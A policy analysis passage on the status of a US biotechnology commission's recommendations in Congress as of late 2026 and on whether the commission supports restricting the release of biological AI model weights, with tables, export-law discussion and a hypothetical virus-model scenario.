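Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, said the discussion had dwelt on "all sorts of scary things". He asked a witness, McKnight, how AI could help companies and researchers find biosecurity risks. The commission has a similar hope for AI in its proposals for DNA screening.

Neither Joyce's statement nor Crenshaw's question takes a position on a particular law. Joyce asked whether present safeguards were good enough but did not say what should replace them if they were not. His committee is one of the five that must consider the National Biotechnology Initiative Act.

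The House Science Committee, which has the main responsibility for that act in the House, took up the subject on 16 September 2026 in its *Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), titled "Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity: Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race". The title pairs safety with competition, as the commission does.

When the sponsors of the data bills discuss AI, they focus mainly on its need for better data. The commission argues for the Living Library because future models will need suitable training data to produce discoveries in medicine, agriculture and industry. Its summary of the WOBD bill mentions training models and competing with China. Congress has largely left the possible misuse of those models to the biosecurity hearings and to separate bills on testing or restricting AI models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues needed an appendix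 of about 15 pages to cover legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

### Where each proposal stands

The table is current as of early December 2026. A bill marked "introduced" has a number and sponsors, and may have had a hearing, but has not become law.

| Recommendation | Bill or provision | Furthest stage reached | Difference from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1a White House coordination office | National Biotechnology Initiative Act (S. 1387, H.R. 2756) | Senate committee hearing, March 2026 | Adds a 20-year initiative; costs more |
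| 2.4a Data as critical infrastructure | Khanna amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill | Submitted; apparently no floor vote | Seems limited to genetic and biometric data |
| 2.5b Limits on Chinese suppliers | BIOSECURE Act | Law, December 2025 | Covers more agencies; long transition |
| 3.3a Rules on investment in China | COINS Act | Law, December 2025 | Biotechnology not listed, but the Treasury can add it |
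| 3.3b Country-wide export controls | None in the commission's summer 2026 updates | Commerce can act without a new law | Not applicable |
| 4.1a Web of Biological Data | Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307, S. 4770) | Introduced, June 2026 | Very similar in outline |
| 4.1b Standards for AI-ready data | AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907, S. 4069); SCALE Biology Act (H.R. 8981) | Introduced | Splits data from measurement; a separate provision for defense data is law |
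| 4.1c Sequencing on public lands | America's Living Library Act (H.R. 7832, S. 4023) | Introduced; also submitted as a defense amendment | Sets a 180-day deadline to begin |
| 4.1d Cloud labs | NSF program | Funded, July 2026 | No new law; much larger than proposed |
| 4.2a Keeping sensitive data from China | American Genetic Privacy Act (H.R. 2286) | Introduced | A ban instead of hearings first |
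| 4.3a–b Research centers and $5 billion challenge | None in the commission's summer 2026 updates | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 4.4a Biosecurity body | S. 3741 | Sent to committee | Requires DNA screening; only studies a new body |

### Why the defense proposals passed

In July 2025, after his committee approved its defense bill, Khanna said much work remained, "particularly in matters that fall under the jurisdiction of other committees". A defense law created the commission, and the leaders of the armed services committees appointed most of its members. Those committees write the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. The committees responsible for science, energy, health and public lands have no equivalent bill that regularly carries new programs into law.

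Jurisdiction seems to explain Congress's choices better than cost does. Cost fits some of them, since restricting a Chinese supplier takes little federal money, while the WOBD and the data standards would be expensive. But Congress also approved a new way to fund biomanufacturing in the fiscal 2026 act, so it was willing to support spending when the money went through the Pentagon. The Living Library, which would cost less than the WOBD or the data standards, has not passed.

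Timing also partly explains why the data bills have not passed. They did not exist when Congress wrote the fiscal 2026 act, and the WOBD bill is only six months old. Few bills of any kind pass that quickly. Timing does not explain why the National Biotechnology Initiative Act has not passed, since Congress has had it for 20 months.

Proposals aimed at China were also easier to support because members didn't have to settle how the government should organize biology research. Nearly everyone in Congress can agree that the military shouldn't depend on a company tied to the Chinese army, but members have a harder time agreeing on which department should run a national data system, whose budget to cut to fund it, and what scientists should have to share.

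### Reasons for support and doubt

Supporters mostly repeat the commission's argument about competition. In Bio.News' *NCSEB report urges support in U.S. biotech competitiveness*, the trade association BIO emphasized federal funding that would encourage private investment and repeated the commission's warning that falling further behind would shift global power toward China. BIO's support is unsurprising because its members would receive some of the investment. Support from both parties in Congress is better evidence that the proposals are politically acceptable, but it does not show that they would work.

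The commission's $15 billion request looked awkward from the beginning. Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage* pointed out that federal health agencies were going through severe cuts to their funding and staff at the time. A new data system could be poor value if the agencies that collect and maintain the data are losing people. Supporters can reply that shared data would help a smaller workforce do more, which is plausible once the system works but not while the same staff are building it.

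Privacy is a bigger concern for the WOBD than for the Living Library, whose subjects are plants, animals and microbes. Judd warned that someone might identify patients from combined records. Congress could reduce that risk by writing graded access into the WOBD bill instead of leaving nearly every decision to managers. The American Genetic Privacy Act would not solve this problem, because it concerns disclosure to China, and an American could misuse the records too.

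There are also doubts about how far the federal government should reach. National standards would eventually govern how thousands of laboratories record their work. The coordination office would give the White House more influence over agencies that now set their own research priorities. Even the Living Library could become controversial, because a thorough survey of federal land might find rare species, and some landowners and mining companies could fear new restrictions as a result. The support of senators from both parties in western states suggests that this fear has not been decisive so far.

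A week after the final report came out, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could consider competitiveness in a broader context than the Defense Department and China. The suggestion matters because defense bills have been the commission's best route into law, but a data system for medicine, farming and ecology is hard to design well in a bill about the military.

### How the commission counts its progress

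The commission publishes a running count of its results. Two editions from the summer of 2026 allow a comparison:

| Measure | 1 June 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations with bipartisan action in either chamber | 36 | 40 |
| Separate bipartisan bills introduced | 29 | 32 |
| Provisions signed into law | 26 | 26 |
| Recommendations included in White House actions | 9 | 9 |

By August, 40 of the 49 recommendations, or 82 percent, had received some "legislative action". The commission does not define the term, which appears to include steps well short of a law. Over those two months, only bills and legislative action increased, while the number of enacted provisions stayed the same.

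The 26 provisions also do not amount to 26 completed recommendations, because the commission counts provisions that reflect its advice "either in full or in part", and several could relate to the same recommendation. For instance, a provision on the Pentagon's biological data could count even though the government-wide standards do not exist. The figures are a fair measure of how much attention the commission has attracted, but a much weaker measure of how much of its plan is in force.

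The commission has become more pessimistic about the race with China. In July it published an analysis claiming that China was following the commission's own "playbook" in national strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. It said Congress had made important progress but China was moving faster. The playbook claim is hard to accept as stated, because the commission also says China has treated biotechnology as a priority for 20 years. Chinese officials may well have read the final report, but they had their own reasons for doing these things.

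The commissioners and their staff have spent their last months preparing material that others can use after the commission closes. They have published draft text that members of Congress can adapt for bills not yet introduced. They had visited 24 states by August and involved more than 400 organizations in their events. In September they released papers on critical minerals and on brain-computer interfaces, and their newsletter said the commission had four months left (NSCEB).

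Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress in January 2027 will expire, days after the commission does. Their sponsors can introduce them again, and Young and Padilla both have Senate terms that last until 2029. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, may also keep Congress's attention on the subject. It published its own biotechnology recommendations in November 2026 and soon publicized companies' support for them in *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026).

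## Does the commission endorse or reject restrictions on model weights?

The commission neither endorses nor rejects restrictions on model weights. None of its 49 recommendations mentions weights. The parts of the final report where a position would most naturally appear, on export controls, biological data, research centers and biosecurity, contain no proposal to control weights and no statement that the government should leave them alone. The technical glossary has no entry for weights or open models.

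The omission does not amount to a decision. The commission also wrote a classified annex, and it said in the final report that it expected to expand on its recommendations as the technology advanced. Anyone who cites the final report for or against restrictions on weights is inferring a position from passages about other subjects. The commission's earlier papers help in judging those inferences, because its staff had considered the oversight of models directly.

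### The 2024 staff papers

In January 2024, the commission's staff published a series of papers on "AIxBio", the combination of AI and biotechnology. One of them, NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), sorts the dangers by the kind of tool, the skill of the user and the user's intentions. Leaving intentions aside, the staff saw these risks:

| User | Chatbots | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Might wrongly believe they knew enough to make a weapon | No current concern, because the tools took expertise in biology and computing |
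| Expert | No current concern | Could design more harmful pathogens, or ones that evade screening or detection; small chance of designing something harmful by accident |

The staff admitted that few studies had measured the risk. Scientists had used design tools to generate potentially risky sequences on a computer, but nobody had shown that such sequences could produce a harmful agent.

Parts of this assessment are out of date. The staff thought a chatbot that could run design tools for a beginner was "still far from a reality", although one company had announced an in-house version. Ordinary chatbots can now operate such software. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported making working viruses from genomes generated with Evo models. This shows that a model can generate a complete, working genome, but it isn't evidence that someone could make a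 weapon this way, because the viruses infect only bacteria.

The staff come closest to a policy on releasing models in NSCEB's companion paper, *Policy Options for AIxBio*. In one option, federal agencies would bring AI developers and scientific journals together to write guidance on publishing the code of models that someone could use for harm. The same group could also write guidance on guardrails for publicly available biological models. In another option, Congress would authorize NIST, in consultation with the intelligence agencies, to set up an independent group to assess the risks of models. The group would have to work quickly to avoid holding up innovation.

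Both options were mild. The first concerned guidance rather than rules, and it referred to code, not weights. A person who has the weights as well as the code can use the model at once, without gathering data or paying for training. The staff presented everything in the paper as ideas under consideration, not positions the commission had adopted.

### The reply from four organizations

In their April 2024 *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues supported most of the staff's options but wanted several to go further. They wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology program, and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University.

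They asked the commission to concentrate on two abilities. One is helping someone bring back a virus that could cause a pandemic and is extinct or exists only in laboratories. The other is helping someone create a new or enhanced biological agent that could cause a pandemic. They thought this narrow focus would leave the vast majority of work on AI and biology unobstructed.

Unlike the staff, Hopkins and colleagues wrote about weights explicitly. They noted that the developers of many biological design tools make the weights widely available, and that academic scientists regard sharing as an important norm. They wanted funders, developers and distributors to reconsider this practice for tools whose abilities could increase the most serious risks, but did not propose ending it in general.

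They also wanted the law to require tests for pandemic-level risks before a developer deployed a highly capable model, and a federal agency to audit the results. The independent group the staff had suggested would have the job of keeping such risks from becoming "fully open-source". Scientists would have only controlled access to model outputs that made a pandemic more likely, such as new data on how a virus spreads.

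The four organizations thought the staff had chosen to intervene too late. By the time a scientist submits a paper, collaborators have usually shared the dangerous information across many computers, often with little security. Journals have also said they do not want to make these decisions. The organizations argued that an emphasis on publication would be "a failed strategy" and that the government should review risky models before anyone funds or starts the work. This argument is even stronger for weights than for papers, because a developer can't correct or withdraw a file that others have already copied.

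The staff had suggested comparing the United States with its rivals so that oversight did not give away an advantage. Hopkins and colleagues disagreed here too, replying that such comparisons were useful but that the main purpose of oversight should be to protect the public.

### Which options reached the final report

The table follows the main options from January 2024 to April 2025.

| Option in the staff paper | What became of it |
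|---|---|
| Central office to collect and standardize biological data | Became the Web of Biological Data and the NIST standards (4.1a, 4.1b) |
| National network of cloud labs | Kept (4.1d) |
| Office to compare the United States with its rivals | Kept, for several technologies (1.3a) |
| Computing cluster for AI in biology | Partly kept, through research centers with supercomputers (4.3a) |
| Yearly intelligence assessment of risks from AI in biology | Partly kept, as briefings on what the agencies need (3.3d) |
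| Independent group to assess models | Partly kept at most; the biosecurity body would test "advanced tools" (4.4a) |
| Guidance on publishing code and on guardrails for public models | No recommendation |
| NIST consortium on AI and biotechnology | No recommendation |

The commission kept far more of the options for promoting biological AI than of the options for overseeing it, and it dropped the option closest to a policy on weights. It also did not recommend the mandatory tests that the four organizations had requested.

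This is weak evidence that the commissioners did not want to restrict the release of models. They do not say why they dropped the idea. They may have disliked it, or they may have preferred to leave it to the new biosecurity body. Every commissioner had to agree to the final report, so one or two doubters could have kept a proposal out.

### Passages that could support restrictions

In Recommendation 3.3b, the commission asks the Commerce Department to consider blocking the sale of certain American biotechnology "items" to China. In export law, an item can be a physical good, software or technology. Commerce added some software for DNA synthesizers to its control list in 2021, and in January 2025 it classified the weights of certain AI models as technology. The department could therefore carry out the recommendation by controlling weights.

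However, the commissioners were probably thinking of machines. In the introduction to the final report, they describe the same proposal as controls on "specific types of biotechnology equipment", and at the end of 3.3b they discuss how allies could control "equipment of concern". They also refer to blocking a sale, which fits open-weight models badly because anyone can download them for free. The word "items" could cover weights that an American company keeps private and licenses to customers in China, but the commissioners do not ask for such a control.

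The "advanced tools" that the proposed biosecurity body would test could include AI models. The commissioners use the phrase when discussing laboratory tests of equipment, though, so they may have meant something like a new DNA synthesizer. They also don't say what would happen if a tool did badly. The body might warn users, help the developer fix the problem or try to stop the release, and each would need different legal powers.

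Two other passages connect the commission more closely with AI. The commissioners write that biosecurity policy has traditionally worked by controlling access to pathogens, and that "these practices and policies must evolve" as researchers develop abilities such as AI-powered protein design. Their diagram of a consolidated approach to biosecurity also lists President Biden's 2023 order on AI among existing federal activities. That order required companies to report on some biological models, but President Trump had revoked it before the final report came out. The passages show that the commissioners considered AI part of the problem, but not what they wanted to do about weights.

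The most appealing argument for restricting model weights draws on the commissioners' statements about China. They write in the executive summary that "China does not have a right to American research". They also complain that China exploits public biological data from around the world while closing off its own. Chinese developers can download American open-weight models as easily as public data, without giving anything in return.

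But the commissioners do not propose closing public data in response. They would protect bulk and sensitive data, and they accept that most data on plants, animals and microbes are already in open databases. Their sentence about American research follows a warning about corporate espionage and Chinese investment, which are ways of getting things the owner did not mean to share, whereas a developer who publishes weights shares them deliberately.

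### Passages that could count against restrictions

The commissioners do not object to export controls in principle, and they recommend considering some. They doubt how much time such controls would gain in containing biotechnology, and this doubt applies to model weights too, since anyone can copy a file. It applies more to published weights than to private ones, because a company can guard a single file more easily than it can guard the knowledge of a thousand employees.

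Opponents of restriction could also cite the commissioners' criticism of moratoria and lists. A general ban on releasing biological models would stop work much as a moratorium does, and a list of forbidden models would soon be out of date. The commissioners nevertheless call moratoria and lists "good starting points", and part of their complaint is that the government rarely checks whether its tools work. A rule based on what a particular model could do would be closer to the flexible assessments that the staff suggested in 2024, and would be neither a moratorium nor a list.

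The commission's wish for data to be widely used is the weakest argument against restricting model weights, because its proposed Web of Biological Data (WOBD) is meant to "protect and control access" to data as well as make them easier to find. Applied to models, the same approach would mean releasing most of them openly and managing access to a few, though the commissioners do not draw this analogy themselves.

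Advocates on either side can fairly cite the commission's general attitude that controls should be narrow, backed by evidence and easy to change. That attitude would rule out a blanket ban on open-weight biological models, but not a restriction on a few models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests.

### Federal rules on weights, past and present

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government if they used more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to train a model mainly on biological sequences. For other models the threshold was 10²⁶, a thousand times higher. Companies above either threshold had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model had done in safety tests. The order did not stop them from publishing the weights.

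A rough calculation shows why biology needed its own threshold. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations for each weight and each unit of data. For the largest version of Evo 2, with its 40 billion weights and nine trillion letters of training data, that gives:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 20 times the biological threshold but about a fiftieth of the general one. The order would not have covered Evo 2 anyway, because Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a month before the model's release, and its reporting rule applied to companies, whereas the Arc Institute is a nonprofit. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2024 that BioMap's largest model had exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six, but an American reporting rule would not normally apply to a model trained in China.

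The 2023 order also called for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government watch for new risks and prepare to act if they appeared.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued in January 2025, would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule had no lower threshold for biological models, and it exempted models whose weights anyone could download. Evo 2 would have been exempt both because it was trained with less compute and because its weights are public. Commerce never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

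The Trump administration has generally favored open release. Its AI Action Plan encourages developers to produce open-source and open-weight models, and the July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not restrict purely computational work unless an entity of concern takes part. In 2024, Hopkins and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether any federal agency had authority to audit a model or to act if tests showed it was dangerous. Congress has still not granted that authority for biological models.

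Ordinary export rules are stricter for weights shared with a limited group than for published weights, even though limited sharing is more cautious. Software and technology generally fall outside the rules once the owner has made them available to the public without limits on further distribution. A scientist who posts weights on an open website therefore needs no export license, even though people in China can download them. If the scientist instead sends the weights only to vetted users, they remain unpublished and the rules can apply. The burden is usually small, because most unpublished biological models would need a license only for embargoed countries, restricted buyers or forbidden uses such as weapons.

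If Commerce wanted to use recommendation 3.3b to restrict open-weight models, it would have to make an exception to its treatment of published material, as it has done for some encryption software. It could also face a First Amendment lawsuit, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the amendment covers computer source code. Whether it also covers weights is unsettled, and lawyers could argue that weights are different because no human writes or reads them.

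### Proposals on managed access, testing and security

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, states that 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. About 14 percent of the highest-performing tools, or one in seven, therefore both have high potential for misuse and are fully open source. In a wider survey of 375 tools, only 3 percent had any safeguards.

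These figures partly support both sides. Open release is common among the tools that cause the most concern, so a policy that didn't address it would miss much of the problem. But a well-targeted restriction would not affect most leading tools. The classification relies on experts' judgment of what each tool could do, since nobody has measured how much most of them would help a person make a weapon.

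One proposal, from Bloomfield and colleagues, would restrict model weights by keeping any model trained on highly hazardous data inside a secure platform. This avoids having to judge every model, but it would not cover models that developers train on data already in public archives.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include an appendix on legal liability for biological risks from AI models and another on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden used for his reporting requirement. Liability could influence a developer's decision without a licensing system. It would work better against a large company than a university group with little money. A court would also have to trace the harm to a particular model.

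Some members of Congress, like biosecurity groups, support testing before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems and would bar developers from deploying a system unless they took part. But it applies only to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a model like Evo 2 would again be far below the threshold.

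A lower threshold would solve only part of this problem. Training an existing open-weight model further on virus data takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, but may produce a more worrying model. A rule for biological models would probably have to consider the training data or the model's tested abilities as well as its size.

Other proposals would make weights harder to steal. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) reports that in September 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill directing the government's cybersecurity agency to improve protection for biotechnology, biomanufacturing and sensitive genomic data. The bill's aim is close to that of the commission's recommendation 2.4a, on critical infrastructure. Stronger defenses could protect a valuable model that a company keeps on its own servers, if the agency counted the model as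 part of the company's biotechnology. They would make no difference to a model the developer has already published.

AI companies have backed other parts of the commission's program. OpenAI has endorsed the WOBD bill and the two bills on standards, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026). These bills are mainly about data and measurement, so a company can support all three without taking a position on whether scientists should publish the weights of biological models.

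Of these ideas, the commission comes closest to endorsing stronger security, since it wants the biosecurity body to help with cybersecurity policies that involve "biological algorithms and data". It may also refer to testing, but only vaguely. It proposes managed access for data but not for models.

### One virus model, from grant to download

Suppose a university laboratory has a federal grant to study a bird flu virus. The scientists measure how thousands of small changes to one of the virus's surface proteins affect its ability to enter human cells. They can do this with harmless particles that carry only the protein, so the experiment need not involve a dangerous live virus. They then train a model on the results and post the weights online.

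If Congress and the agencies adopted every recommendation, this is how the commission's program would affect each step:

| Step | Recommendation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take the measurements | 4.1d, 4.4a | A cloud lab could run the experiment; the biosecurity body could set good practice |
| Prepare and share the data | 4.1a, 4.1b | The laboratory would make the data AI-ready and connect them to the WOBD, whose managers could limit access |
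| Keep the data from China | 4.2a | Little or none, because the data do not identify people |
| Train the model | 4.3a, 4.3b | A research center could supply a supercomputer, and the $5 billion challenge might supply money |
| Test the model | 4.4a | The biosecurity body could test it if "advanced tools" included models, but the laboratory would not have to submit it |
| Store the weights | 2.4a, 4.4a | The laboratory might get help with cybersecurity |
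| Publish the weights | None | The laboratory would decide |
| Download the weights in China | Possibly 3.3b | None, unless Commerce counted weights as items and made an exception to its treatment of published material |
| Order DNA based on the model's output | 4.4a | The supplier would screen the order |

The program would help the laboratory at nearly every step up to publication, and most of the protection would apply to the data early on or to the DNA near the end. The early protection also has gaps. Hopkins and colleagues wanted cloud labs to verify samples, check customers and keep records of experiments before the government built a national network of these labs, but none of the network's three phases in Recommendation 4.1d includes such checks.

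Publishing the weights could also undo some of the protection around the data. Suppose the managers of the WOBD let only approved researchers see the measurements. The laboratory would still have its own copy and could train and publish a model. Anyone who downloaded the weights could then use the model to predict how a particular change would affect the virus, without having the original measurements. If the model were accurate, its predictions would be nearly as useful as the measurements, and would also cover changes that nobody had measured.

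Senator Todd Young said the WOBD bill would "secure U.S. biological data from exploitation by the Chinese Communist Party", according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026). For this dataset, that would be true only if the rules for using the data also covered models trained on them. A data-use agreement could, for example, let scientists publish a model's results freely but require a review before they released its weights.

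In recommendation 6.1d, the commission wants the State Department to negotiate reciprocal data-sharing agreements with other countries, and it names Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea as allies with valuable data. The agreements would cover how each side collects, stores and uses the data. Unless the agreements also covered models, a British laboratory could train one on American data and publish the weights under British law.

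The grant may be the government's best opportunity to intervene. A funding agency could require the laboratory to describe any planned model in its application, have someone test it, and delay publishing the weights if the tests found a serious danger. This would put the review before the work began, as Hopkins and colleagues wanted. Agencies already use grant conditions to control where scientists buy DNA. The commissioners do not suggest this approach for models, but it would fit the proposed biosecurity body's job of making standards consistent across funding agencies. It would not apply to companies that pay for their own research.

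Once the weights were public, the main protection left would be DNA screening, which the November 2026 policy requires only for buyers with federal funding. Someone overseas could also use a supplier that American rules don't cover.
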